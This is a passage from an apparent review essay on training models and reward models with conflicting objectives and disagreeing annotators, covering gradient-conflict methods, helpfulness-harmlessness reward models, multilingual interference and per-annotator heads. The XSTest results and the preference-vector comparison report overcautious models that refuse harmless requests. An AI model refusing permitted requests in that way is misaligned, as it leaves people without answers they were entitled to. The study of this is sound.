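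One example in the paper closely resembles two people who disagree about everything. There are two prompts with two answers each, and the two objectives have opposite labels for both pairs. After 100 steps, the weighted loss had fallen from 0.46 to 0.20 with the plain weighted sum, 0.22 with RACO and 0.27 with CAGrad. Over the same steps, the loss on the first objective rose from 1.41 to 2.87 with the weighted sum, 2.19 with RACO and 1.77 with CAGrad. The lowest possible weighted loss is 0.20, and the loss on the first objective is 3.00 at that point. Because RACO keeps CAGrad's convergence guarantee, the conflict-averse methods only delay the compromise that the weighted sum reaches, as they did on the bakery pair.

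In the main experiments, RACO did better than the plain weighted sum. One dataset contained 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Each pair had one label for the summary people judged better and another, for conciseness, that always favored the shorter summary. The labels disagreed on 60% of the pairs. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with five different weightings, and compared RACO with a weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, which adapts the weights during training. RACO gave the best trade-offs on held-out pairs. With unequal weights, the other methods generally improved the objective with the larger weight but worsened the other, while RACO improved both.

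Both objectives could improve only because the model got better at the pairs on which they agree. Each objective's score was the average of sigmoid(z), where z is the log-probability of the winning summary minus that of the losing one. On a disputed pair, the two objectives have opposite values of z, and sigmoid(z) + sigmoid(−z) is always 1, so any gain for quality is an equal loss for conciseness.

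To test RACO on helpfulness and harmlessness, Chen and colleagues trained four Qwen and Gemma models of about four billion parameters each and had GPT-5.1 compare the answers. With equal weights on the two objectives, RACO's win rates against the two baselines ranged from 47% to 71%. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, they ranged from 53% to 77%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 83 or 166 prompts, too few to reliably distinguish 47% from 53%.

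Chen and colleagues also tuned RACO, trying several values of c for each model family and settling on values from 0.4 to 0.8, but their main text mentions no search over learning rates for the weighted sum. RACO and GAPO may well be useful, but neither study rules out that the gains came from a poorly tuned baseline, as Kurin and colleagues found for earlier gains.

### One reward model for both objectives

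Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied an earlier stage, where human comparisons become a single score. They trained reward models on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, on the harmlessness part, and on both together. They used six small base models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families and three random seeds, for a total of 54 reward models.

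Each model was tested on held-out comparisons of the kind it had trained on, and the models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were less accurate than those trained on only one. The largest SmolLM2 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, got 74.5% of comparisons right when trained on helpfulness alone, 73.8% when trained on harmlessness alone and 73.2% when trained on both. The smallest, with 135 million parameters, got 70.3%, 70.6% and 64.4%. On average across the six base models, the version trained on both scored about four percentage points below the mean of the two versions trained on one.

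Tanwar and Atanasova also report that the mixed models often did worse than a specialist on public benchmarks, sometimes by a wide margin. On dangerous requests, the mixed models preferred a refusal 42% of the time, compared with 96% for the harmlessness specialists. But a specialist can score well here simply by preferring refusals. XSTest checks for this by including harmless requests that contain alarming words. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

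| Trained on | Should refuse | Should respond | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7 | 5.8 | 52.2 |
| Helpfulness | 11.5 | 91.4 | 51.4 |
| Both | 86.1 | 63.9 | 75.0 |

The harmlessness specialists nearly always scored a refusal above an answer, and the helpfulness specialists nearly always did the reverse, so the overall accuracy of each was close to chance. Only the mixed models could distinguish the two kinds of request to any useful degree. A specialist was more accurate than the mixed models in each column, but the mixed models were much better reward models for a system that has to handle both kinds of request.

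This also complicates what Tanwar and Atanasova call behavioural retention: of the test cases that at least one specialist gets right, the share that the mixed model also gets right. Retention averaged 62% on safety tests and 57% on helpfulness tests. If one specialist always prefers refusals and the other always prefers answers, one of them is right on every case, and a mixed model that guessed at random would score about 50%.

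Their experiments on individual neurons give more direct evidence of interference. For each specialist, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its own data. Setting these to zero in the helpfulness models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by about 7 points and raised it on safety tests by about 5. Neurons that improved performance on one objective therefore often reduced it on the other.

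About half of the neurons selected for either objective were selected for both, compared with 30% in a random baseline. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on safety tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons selected for only one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points, though there were only about half as many of them.

Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model and checked whether the two changes moved its accuracy in the same direction. They scored agreement as +1 and opposition as −1. On safety tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, while randomly chosen neurons averaged +0.38. On helpfulness tests, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, which is much weaker evidence of opposition.

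They conclude that the two objectives compete for the same neurons. But both objectives may instead need the same information and use it in opposite ways. A neuron that detects refusals would help either specialist, since one rewards refusals and the other penalises them. Separate heads could give that neuron weights of opposite sign, as in the earlier example with Ruth and Omar, but these models had only one head. The experiment did not include a version with two heads, so it cannot show how much of the loss came from damaged representations and how much from forcing both objectives into one score.

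### Separate training, merged afterwards

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, avoided training on both objectives at once. Starting from the same language model, they used DPO to train a helpful version and a harmless version on PKU-SafeRLHF. They also swapped the winner and loser in every pair to train an unhelpful version and a harmful one. Subtracting the parameters of opposite versions gives two "preference vectors", which they added to the original model:

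θ(merged) = θ(base) + a (θ(helpful) − θ(unhelpful)) + b (θ(harmless) − θ(harmful))

Changing a or b adjusts the balance without further training. With both set to 1, Llama-3.2-3B's reward-model scores rose from 0.25 to 1.39 for helpfulness and from −2.27 to 3.59 for harmlessness. Llama-3.1-8B was more helpful than four baselines but less harmless than the two that used reinforcement learning, scoring 3.25 against 5.44 and 5.57. Those two also refused more harmless factual questions, 19% and 21% against 10%.

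Liang and colleagues describe the loss in performance from combining the two objectives as relatively small. But when they also added vectors for honesty and psychological counselling, the smaller Llama model's helpfulness score fell from 1.39 to 1.01 and its harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.67.

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, give some reason to expect little loss from training for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained simple classifiers on the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between words, in six language models. Where the same heads were informative about both values, the directions for the two values were somewhat similar. This similarity may partly reflect general answer quality, because the helpfulness classifier separated top-rated responses from very poor ones.

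Several differences between the studies could reconcile these findings with Tanwar and Atanasova's. Tanwar and Atanasova compared mixed models with specialists, while the gains for preference vectors are relative to the original model. A model can improve on both objectives and still fall short of each specialist, as GAPO did on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. The preference-vector models were also larger, with three to eight billion parameters, and they wrote answers instead of scoring them. Each was trained on one objective at a time, so no training step combined gradients from both objectives. Neither study varied these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

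The swapped labels also simulate two annotators who disagree on every pair. At the first training step, the gradients of the two versions are exactly opposed. After training, the cosine between their total parameter changes ranged from −0.47 to −0.71, depending on the model and objective. If the two changes are equally long, both versions share a component that makes up 14% to 27% of each change's squared length. This component could be a useful common representation or a side effect of running DPO on the same texts, whatever the labels.

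### From two objectives to two people

The methods in this section use information that pooled human feedback lacks. Each label they use belongs to a known objective with tens of thousands of comparisons, and the user or developer can decide how much each objective should count. If a dataset records who made each judgement, Ruth and Omar could each have a loss too, but one person's few dozen comparisons would give a much noisier gradient than PKU-SafeRLHF does. A user also couldn't reasonably set Omar's weight to 0.05, as they could for an objective.

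Helpfulness and harmlessness are also easier to satisfy together. A reply to the question about locks could explain how to prove ownership to a locksmith, and on most everyday questions the most helpful answer is harmless. When Ruth and Omar disagree on a comparison, a model can't satisfy both, and RACO's results on summaries suggest that even a good algorithm gains only on the pairs where the labels agree.

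Reinforcement learning makes it easier to satisfy both Ruth and Omar, because the language model can write an answer that neither of them has seen. With a separate reward model for each person, GAPO or a weighted sum could favour a reply that says the bakery plan fails on these figures and then explains what savings or lower rent would change. That reply might please both if Ruth wants a clear verdict and Omar wants the risks set out, but not if Omar objects to a machine giving any verdict.

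## Whether shared representations suffer, and how much model size helps

A network trained on both Ruth's and Omar's judgements can fall short for two reasons. It may have too few parameters to represent both ways of judging, in which case a larger network should do better. Or it may have no information about whose judgement to predict, in which case a larger network won't help, because a disputed pair has two correct labels and the network can make only one prediction.

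The English sentence "I am cold" translates differently into French and Spanish. Multilingual translation models usually receive a tag naming the target language, so they need only enough parameters for both languages. Without the tag, a network of any size could only guess the language, at best matching the proportions in its training data. Nearly all experiments on size and interference use such a tag or give each task its own head. They test the effects of limited capacity, so their results apply to disagreeing annotators only if the model is given the annotator's identity.

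### Translation models of four sizes

Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, trained models with 11, 44, 176 and 704 million parameters. Their data paired English with 15 languages, from about 155,000 sentence pairs for Gujarati to 52 million for Czech. For each language, they compared a multilingual model with a bilingual one:

(bilingual loss − multilingual loss) / bilingual loss

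A negative result means interference, and a positive one means that the other languages helped.

In one experiment, Spanish had 15.2 million sentence pairs and made up a fifth of the training data. Interference was severe in models with 11 and 44 million parameters and absent at 176 million. At 704 million, the other languages clearly improved the Spanish translations. Adding more data in other languages hurt the two smallest models but often helped the largest. When Spanish had only 3.8 million pairs and the other languages had 32 times as many, the largest model's loss on Spanish was more than 10% below the bilingual model's.

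The model with 176 million parameters and 15.2 million Spanish pairs behaved much like the model with 44 million parameters and 3.8 million pairs. Both have about 12 parameters per Spanish sentence pair, so interference seems to depend on this ratio more than on size alone. A reward model with seven billion parameters and 100,000 comparisons has 70,000 parameters per comparison. Comparisons and translations are very different data, but this ratio is so much higher that a modern reward model probably has enough capacity to fit both Ruth's and Omar's feedback.

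Similarity between languages made little difference unless Spanish data was scarce. With the full Spanish data, French and Chinese had nearly the same effect on Spanish, and French helped more only when Spanish had just 118,000 pairs. With so little Spanish data, spreading the other data over several languages also helped somewhat. Shaham and colleagues suggest that when one language dominates, using the language tag does little to reduce the training loss. Similarly, if one annotator has 50 comparisons and another has 5,000, the model might hardly use the first annotator's identity, even though it receives it as input.

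The mix of languages was another cause of interference. Developers often sample each language in proportion to its share of the data raised to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the proportions do not change. At T = 5, a common choice, a language with 10% of the data in a two-language mix rises to 39%. For the two larger models, a temperature of 1 or 2 was often better, both for languages with little data and for those with a lot. Some reports of severe interference may therefore reflect a poor choice of T, much as Xin and colleagues found for task weights.

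### Hundreds of languages

Later studies used larger models and many more languages. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters. They fitted the loss on a language with the formula

L = L∞ + A K^φ / N^α + B K^ψ / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. They estimated φ at 0.11, so each added language slightly increases the need for parameters, and ψ at −0.04, so each also slightly reduces the text that the others need.

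To serve four times as many languages without losing performance, a model needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text, which is 32% less text per language. By the same formula, going from one language to 40 takes about two and a half times the parameters. Going from one annotator to 40 would take a similar increase if annotators resembled languages in this respect. Annotators who rate the same answers probably have more in common than languages do.

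Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found even less interference. They trained three-billion-parameter models on 25 to 400 languages, each with 40 billion tokens of English. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When small languages got a larger share, it rose from 2.675 to 2.707. They attribute the harm to limited capacity and noisy text in the small languages, not to the number of languages. Sampling may explain part of the difference from Longpre and colleagues, who sampled all languages equally when they measured the effect of adding more.

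The same holds after pretraining. In *English is Not All You Need* (2026), models fine-tuned on more languages generally improved or stayed level. The one clear exception was the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, when trained to call software functions. Its results peaked at four or five languages and then declined slightly, while the models with 1.7 and eight billion parameters kept their gains.

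Transfer between two languages can also differ by direction. When Longpre and colleagues scored how much each language helped or hurt another, the scores in the two directions had a correlation of −0.11. They measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest, but the result is a reason to test transfer between annotators in both directions, since Omar's data could improve predictions for Ruth even if her data makes predictions for him worse.

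### When a wide layer permits no sharing

More capacity can also remove the benefit of training together, as Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) pointed out in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*. They analysed the same kind of linear network as Hu and colleagues, and also found that all k tasks can reach their best fit at once if the shared layer has at least k features.

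With two tasks and two shared features, each feature can be one task's own rule (the weights that best fit its training data), with heads (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each task then gets the same fit as it would alone, so neither harms or helps the other. If Ruth has supplied 50 comparisons and Omar 5,000, her rule is still fitted to just her 50. Only a narrower layer forces the tasks to share features.

The result is about which solutions exist, but training may find a different one when a task has too little data to determine its rule. Wu and colleagues also note that theories of very large networks suggest the opposite. In the translation experiments, the largest models gained the most from other languages. One likely reason is that a large bilingual model overfits when trained on only a few million sentences, so adding other languages helps it more.

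To test the idea on a real network, they trained an LSTM, an older kind of language network, on six text classification tasks. A shared network worked best with 100 output units, averaging 85.1% accuracy. Six separate networks, each tuned to its best width, totaled 1,205 units and averaged 82.6%. But two of the tasks use sentences from the same collection of film reviews, so training on one may have exposed the network to some of the other's test sentences. On the remaining four tasks, sharing lowered the average from 84.3% to 83.5%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that narrow sharing helps unrelated tasks.

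Even tasks with nearly the same rule can hurt each other if their inputs differ. Wu and colleagues showed this in a simulation with a single shared feature and two tasks whose rules had a cosine similarity of about 0.96. In each task, the inputs varied about 100 times as much along a tenth of the directions as along the others. Adding the second task improved results on the first when both tasks' inputs varied most along the same directions. When those directions differed, it made results on the first worse until the second task supplied many examples.

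Negative transfer between two people does not prove that they disagree, because a task's data determine its rule well only in directions where its inputs vary. Suppose Omar has judged only medical questions and Ruth only business plans. His comparisons may provide little information about what makes a good answer on a business plan, and they could pull the shared feature away from what her prompts require, even if the two have almost identical standards.

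Wu and colleagues also prove that enough data from one task will eventually help the other if the sine of the angle between the two tasks' rules, times a measure of how unevenly the target task's inputs vary, is at most 1/3. In their demonstration this product is roughly 28, so the theorem does not explain the improvement they observed there.

Another result applies to tasks with the same inputs but different labels, as is usual when a panel judges the same answers. If the shared layer has fewer features than there are tasks, it keeps the directions that account for most of the weighted label variation across all tasks. Suppose nine annotators judge by tone, one judges by arithmetic, and the two qualities are unrelated. A single shared feature will represent tone, which doesn't help the tenth annotator's head predict that person's judgments. Limited capacity can therefore reduce accuracy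 for the minority alone, unless the minority also judges by tone but prefers the opposite.

### Task pairs in larger networks

An early study of vision tasks seemed to show a large benefit from model size. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained networks on pairs of five tasks, such as finding edges and estimating depth, using 3.9 million images of indoor scenes. They compared each paired network with two single-task networks that together required the same computation. On average, pairing made performance 1.15% worse in networks with four million parameters but 13.54% better in networks with 16.5 million.

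The averages exaggerate the change. The ten pairs give 20 effects, one for each task in a pair, and the number of harmful effects fell only from nine to eight. The median effect was a gain of about 1.4% at both sizes. In the larger network, the whole average improvement comes from five very large gains, four of them in edge detection, and the other 15 effects average slightly below zero. The pairs that worked well in one network also mostly did not work well in the other, with a correlation of just 0.08.

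Scarce data did not make sharing more useful either. With 5% of the images, the average gain in the larger network dropped to 2.6%. The expectation that sharing will help annotators with few labels therefore needs testing.

In *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities*, Li, Ju and colleagues (2023) looked for a case where a larger model would not fix the harm from training tasks together. Their model predicted which users of a social network belong to each of 100 communities, using a shared encoder and a separate head for each community. For one YouTube community, they tried ten others as training partners and picked the most harmful. The harm persisted at every encoder width they tested, from 32 to 2,048 units per layer.

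A shortage of units or of separate heads is not a good explanation, because two tasks do not need 2,048 units and each task has its own head. Li and colleagues point to the structure of the social network, where information spreads from user to user along different paths in different communities, and one encoder has to process both. They also trained on only 10% of each community's members, so a wide encoder could fit the labels in many ways and learn features that generalize badly for one of the tasks. The experiment covers a single pair of tasks chosen for its bad result, so it shows that a larger model can fail to help, but not how often this happens.

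Li and colleagues sorted the 100 communities into 20 groups, each with its own network, and this worked better than one network for all. On YouTube, it raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 43.4 to 49.6, even though the single network had as many parameters as the 20 group networks combined. Which tasks share parameters can therefore matter more than how many parameters there are. Li and colleagues also could not build good groups just by adding helpful partners. For one target community, accuracy started to fall after two or three partners, even though each had helped on its own.

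### Separating the layers with the most conflict

A more selective remedy is to separate only the layers in which gradients conflict. In *Recon*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) first train a fully shared network for a quarter of the usual time. At every step, they count, for each layer, the pairs of tasks whose gradients have a cosine similarity below a threshold. They then give each task its own copy of the layers with the highest total counts and train the new network from scratch.

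The table compares joint training with and without Recon. Performance is the average difference from separate single-task networks, in percent.

| Dataset | All layers shared | With Recon | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaid digits and clothing | −0.94 | −0.33 | 1.4% |
| CelebA, 40 facial attributes | 0.55 | 1.92 | 57% |
| Cityscapes, street scenes | −79.32 | −12.63 | 14% |
| PASCAL-Context, everyday scenes | −4.82 | −0.66 | 27% |
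| NYUv2, indoor scenes | 0.75 | 4.14 | 0.5% |

Recon improved the average on all five datasets, though by very different amounts. The large change on Cityscapes comes almost entirely from one measure of depth error, which was 30 for a separate network, 116 for the shared network and 43 with Recon.

On the digits and clothing, Recon reduced the number of "severe" conflicts by 67% to 79%, depending on the training algorithm. PCGrad, CAGrad and MGDA alone changed it by less than 8%. But Shi and colleagues count a conflict as severe if the cosine is below −0.01, which includes any angle above about 90.6 degrees. The share of all gradient pairs with a negative cosine fell only from about 44% to 41%. Recon removed many of the stronger conflicts, but most of the conflicts in that group were still mild.

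When Shi and colleagues separated randomly chosen layers instead, the networks were much larger than with Recon but did worse, in one case by 25 percentage points on one task. Extra parameters alone therefore do not explain Recon's gains. The layers that Recon selected were much the same across datasets and depended mainly on the type of network, so a conflict between Ruth and Omar in some layer may reflect the architecture as much as their disagreement.

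Shi and colleagues also prove that one small training step lowers the total loss more when each task has its own copy of the selected layers than when the tasks share them. The proof does not require conflict, since its condition also holds for two gradients of equal length that are ten degrees apart. It covers only the training loss, where separate copies have an obvious advantage, and does not show whether they improve predictions for new examples.

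Training can also determine which parts of a network the tasks share. *Flexible Multi-task Networks by Learning Parameter Allocation* tests this on two copies of a digit-recognition task and two copies of the same task with rotated digits. Each pair of identical tasks ended up using the same components, and the rotated pair used a different set from the unrotated pair. Accuracy was 96.8%, compared with 95.7% when all four tasks shared everything.

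All these networks had information about which task they were performing before researchers separated their layers, so the gains come from less sharing or more capacity. Giving Ruth and Omar their own layers in a pooled reward model, or demographic groups their own adapters, would also add information about who is judging. An improvement could then come from the extra parameters, the extra information or both.

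### Larger models of human preferences

The closest evidence on model size and human feedback comes from *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. In each pair, the answer with more net votes counted as better. The models received no information about who had voted.

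On tests with correct answers, such as mathematics and code, the largest model kept improving with more data, while the smallest did not improve. On tests of subjective preference, more data did not reduce any model's loss, and the models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters did about equally well.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the people behind these tests had different tastes in style from the forum's voters. They added four style features, such as length and the use of headings, to the model's score and fitted the weights to the test judgements. After this correction, the largest model did better than the seven-billion-parameter model on judgements by people, though not on those by GPT-4. Size began to help once the fitted weights gave the model a little information about whose taste it should predict. More training data still did not help, so style explains only part of the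 problem.

The gap between objective and subjective tests remained after further training on about 800,000 preference pairs, even with the style correction. The seven-billion-parameter model chose the right answer to difficult exam questions 70.3% of the time, and the 72-billion-parameter model 79.3%. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, the smaller model matched users' choices 66.8% of the time and the larger one 68.9%. Missing information about the users would explain why the larger model did only two points better there, but so would careless or arbitrary choices.

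Training resolved some apparent conflicts. Early on, the models predicted 82% of the forum's votes when the longer answer had won but only 57% when the shorter one had. With more data, accuracy rose steadily where the shorter answer had won and did not fall where the longer one had. These were different pairs of answers, so a model that learned to recognize a good short answer could get both kinds right.

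### Telling the causes apart

When people disagree about the same pair, a pooled model has a maximum accuracy that added capacity cannot raise. Suppose two annotators agree 73% of the time. If every pair splits the panel 84 to 16, a model that always predicts the majority is right 84% of the time. If 46% of the pairs are unanimous and the rest split evenly, it is right only 73% of the time. Other patterns with the same agreement rate fall in between. A pooled model that levels off in this range as it grows may have learned all it can about individual choices from the pooled data.

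Levelling off does not show whether the annotators have stable differences or choose at random. Because these two causes should produce different patterns of results, researchers could distinguish them by training models of several sizes on the same comparisons, once pooled and once with each annotator's identity, and testing them on new choices by the same people.

| Cause of the errors | Pooled model as it grows | Model with identities as it grows |
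|---|---|---|
| Too few parameters | Improves | Improves, and loses less when annotators are added |
| Stable differences, identity missing | Levels off on disputed pairs | Stays ahead of the pooled model on disputed pairs |
| Random choices | Levels off on disputed pairs | Levels off at about the same accuracy |

If the missing information is a fact about the user, such as the savings behind the bakery plan, adding it to the prompt should help, but rater identities may not. The model with identities also needs a control with the same number of parameters and shuffled identities, because its better results could otherwise come from the parameters in the extra heads.

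Larger models are also better at judging answers in general, so their accuracy for Ruth will probably rise even if sharing has not improved. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, raise the same problem for languages, where common measures of transfer also count a model's general improvement in the source language. They corrected for this and found that, across 20 models, transfer improved more slowly with model size than expected. For annotators, the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of training at each model size is therefore more informative than either accuracy alone.

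Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness give a partial example. The mixed model trailed the specialists by about six percentage points at the smallest SmolLM2 size and by one at the largest. This suggests that the smaller models lacked capacity, which is plausible because the two objectives came with different prompts, and a larger model could often infer from the prompt which one applied. A prompt about a bakery doesn't indicate whether Ruth or Omar will judge the answer.

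## Experiments that treat each annotator as a task

The most direct tests of whether a model can use an annotator's identity come from text classification, where people decide whether a post is hateful, ironic or angry. Several public datasets record who gave each label, and some annotators have labelled thousands of posts. Researchers can use these data to test directly for negative transfer to individual annotators, but few studies report such a test, and many score only how well a model predicts the majority vote.

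### Five ways to model a panel

| Design | What annotators share | What belongs to one person or group |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | The whole model | Nothing |
| Separate models | Nothing after pretraining | A whole model |
| Annotator heads | The encoder | A head for each person |
| Annotator identifier or embedding | The encoder and the head | A name or a list of numbers |
| Cluster heads | The encoder | A head for each group of similar annotators |

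The majority-label model trains only on the label that wins a vote for each text, which leaves out the dissenting labels. An identifier is a name added to the text, such as "annotator 3", and an embedding is a list of numbers that the model learns for each annotator. According to Xu and Jurgens, embeddings suit datasets with thousands of annotators and few labels from each, where separate heads have too few labels to learn from.

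### Heads and separate models

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) compared the first three designs on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators judged whether posts were hate speech. Each labeled 4,807 posts on average, and each post received about three labels. All the models started from BERT, an early pretrained language model. The table gives F1 scores in percent. It includes a "multi-label" version, which has one output layer with a yes-or-no output for each annotator.

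| Model | Predicting the majority label | Predicting each person's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 57.3 | – |
| Separate models | 53.5 | 60.9 |
| Multi-label | 56.9 | 60.7 |
| Annotator heads | 59.5 | 63.2 |

The model with one head per annotator predicted individual labels 2.3 points better than separate models did, so there is no sign of negative transfer on average. The multi-label model makes this less certain, because it scored 2.5 points below the model with heads and slightly below the separate models. If the output layers are linear, as the description suggests, the multi-label model and the model with heads share the encoder in the same way and can make exactly the same predictions. The difference between their scores must then come from training, and it is as large as the apparent benefit of sharing.

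The separate models may also have had too little training. Every model went through its data three times, so a typical separate model took about a sixth as many steps as the shared encoder. The scores also pool everyone's labels, so annotators with many labels count the most, and worse predictions for someone with few labels would hardly change the scores.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also tested whether the heads disagreed on the same posts as the annotators. Disagreement among the heads matched disagreement among the annotators better than two standard measures of a single model's uncertainty did, and disagreement among separate models matched it slightly better still. They also trained a model to predict the amount of disagreement from the text alone. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual amount, which they describe as similar to the result for heads. A model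 can therefore predict which posts divide people without information on how individual annotators labeled them.

Their second dataset, GoEmotions, has about 54,000 Reddit posts labelled for six emotions by 82 people. They scored only majority labels here, so the results don't show whether the heads predicted individual annotators well. The majority-label model averaged 46.0 over the six emotions, and the heads averaged 45.2. Many heads had little to learn from, since 29 annotators had fewer than 1,000 training labels each and the emotions were rare. Fear, for example, made up 1.6% of labels, and some heads had no positive examples of at least one emotion.

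Without those 29 annotators, both models averaged 45.3, and the heads scored higher than the majority-label model on four of the six emotions. The gap closed mainly because the majority-label model got worse, while the heads barely improved. The ranges of scores also overlapped throughout, so this is only weak evidence that heads work once people supply enough labels.

### People with few labels

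Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, tested annotator embeddings on datasets with far fewer labels per person. The table gives two F1 scores in percent, one calculated for each person and then averaged over people, and the other calculated over all labels together.

| Dataset | Labels per person | Scoring | Majority label | Heads | Embeddings |
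|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets, 819 people | 60 | Average over people | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| | | All labels together | 72.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
| Irony, 74 people | 192 | Average over people | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| | | All labels together | 60.2 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| Toxic tweets, 334 people | 35 | Average over people | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| | | All labels together | 72.0 | 77.7 | 80.0 |

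Heads beat the majority-label model on all three datasets when all labels were counted together, but did worse on all three when each annotator counted equally. Part of the reason is that heads did poorly for annotators with few labels. On the offensive tweets, where the number of labels per annotator varied widely, the accuracy gap between the quarter of annotators with the fewest labels and the rest was 0.14 with heads, 0.06 with embeddings and 0.03 with the majority-label model.

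Heads did help annotators who often disagreed with the majority. On the toxic tweets, the majority-label model had an accuracy gap of 0.20 between the quarter of annotators who voted with the majority least often and everyone else. With heads, the gap was 0.04.

The irony results need a different explanation, because everyone in that dataset labelled about the same number of texts. Suppose Ruth calls 80% of posts ironic and Omar calls 20% ironic. A model that has learned only these two rates would predict "ironic" for every post Ruth labels and "not ironic" for every post Omar labels. It would score 80 on the table's measure when both people's labels are combined, but only 44 for each person alone, because it cannot separate the posts that person calls ironic from the rest. Heads that had mainly learned how often each person calls a text ironic would therefore do well on all labels together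 but badly on the average over people, as they did here.

The embeddings may not represent much more than this either. The method of Mokhberian and colleagues adds a person's embedding e to the text's representation h and passes the sum to a classification layer that everyone shares. If this layer is linear, with weights w, then

score = w · (h + e) = w · h + w · e

The last term is the same for every text, so it only changes how likely the model is to predict "yes" for that person. It cannot represent differences in what people look for in a text.

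Such a constant would be useless in a reward model, where only differences between scores count. Preference data therefore needs personal weights on features, as in the reward models with a weight vector for each user. The design also keeps the conflict in the encoder, because the text's representation passes through the same w for every annotator. When Ruth and Omar label the same text differently, their gradients on the encoder are exactly opposed, as in a pooled model.

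Models with annotator embeddings still beat the majority-label model by one to three points when scores were averaged over annotators. But they trained on every label, while the majority-label model trained on only one label per text. A pooled model trained on every label would have been a fairer comparison. The study also did not train a separate model for each annotator, so it cannot show whether sharing the encoder caused negative transfer.

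Mokhberian and colleagues also tried an extra loss that pulls together the embeddings of annotators who gave a text the same label. It made almost no difference on the offensive tweets and slightly lowered the average across annotators on the toxic ones. On irony it raised that average from 56.5 to 59.7, largely because training became more reliable. The standard deviation between runs fell from 7.9 points to 0.9.

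Partial pooling, which Xu and Jurgens describe, is another option besides heads and embeddings for people with few labels. It lets annotators' parameters vary around a shared average. Ruth's head could be the average head plus a personal correction, with a penalty that keeps the correction small until she supplies enough labels to justify it. With no labels from her, the model would treat her as a typical annotator.

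### Competitions scored on the whole panel

Learning With Disagreements is a series of competitions for models trained on disputed labels. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, describe the second edition, in which 30 teams submitted predictions. There were four datasets:

- 1,120 tweets about Brexit, all labelled for hate speech by the same six people, three of them Muslim immigrants in Britain
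- 943 Arabic tweets, all labelled for sexism by a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman
- 4,050 conversations with chatbots, labelled for abuse by eight experts in gender studies
- 10,753 tweets, labelled for offensiveness by more than 800 crowd workers

The organisers ranked the teams by cross-entropy, which is lower when the predicted proportions of yes and no are closer to the annotators' real proportions. If Ruth calls a tweet offensive and Omar does not, a model that predicts the opposite for each of them can still get a perfect score, because the proportions are right.

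Cross-entropy also heavily penalises predicting unanimity when annotators disagree. Suppose one of three annotators labels a tweet yes, but all three heads predict no. Counting the heads as votes gives yes a probability of zero, which the scoring replaces with a tiny positive number. If that number is 10⁻¹², the tweet's score is about 9.2, compared with 0.64 for a perfect prediction. A team that counts votes this way can therefore rank badly even if its heads predict most annotators' labels correctly.

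The two highest-ranked teams trained their models to reproduce the proportions directly, though some of the lowest-ranked teams seem to have done the same. Two teams used heads in the style of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues. On the Brexit tweets, one of them scored 0.76 and the other 2.99. The best team scored 0.24, and always giving the most common label scored 2.72. On the Arabic tweets, a team that trained separate models scored 0.55, far better than the 1.89 of the one team known to have used heads there. But the teams' systems differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence of negative transfer.

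*iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues, 2023) describes the system behind the 0.76 result. A model with a separate head for each annotator did worse than an ordinary model with one output on all four datasets, by both cross-entropy and F1. Vitsakis and colleagues suggest conflicting gradients as one possible reason, though they did not measure any gradients. During training, the sum of the annotators' losses stayed fairly stable while the individual losses fluctuated widely.

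Poor training is a more likely explanation, at least on the Brexit tweets. The heads scored 0.46 there and the ordinary model 0.47. For this version of F1, those scores mean that each got fewer than half of the majority labels right. Always answering "not hateful" would have been right about 84% of the time, according to Leonardelli and colleagues. The ordinary model did about as badly as the heads even though it had no separate annotator losses to conflict. Both models apparently used a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, 500 times smaller than the one Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used with BERT on GoEmotions.

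### Four people and eight values

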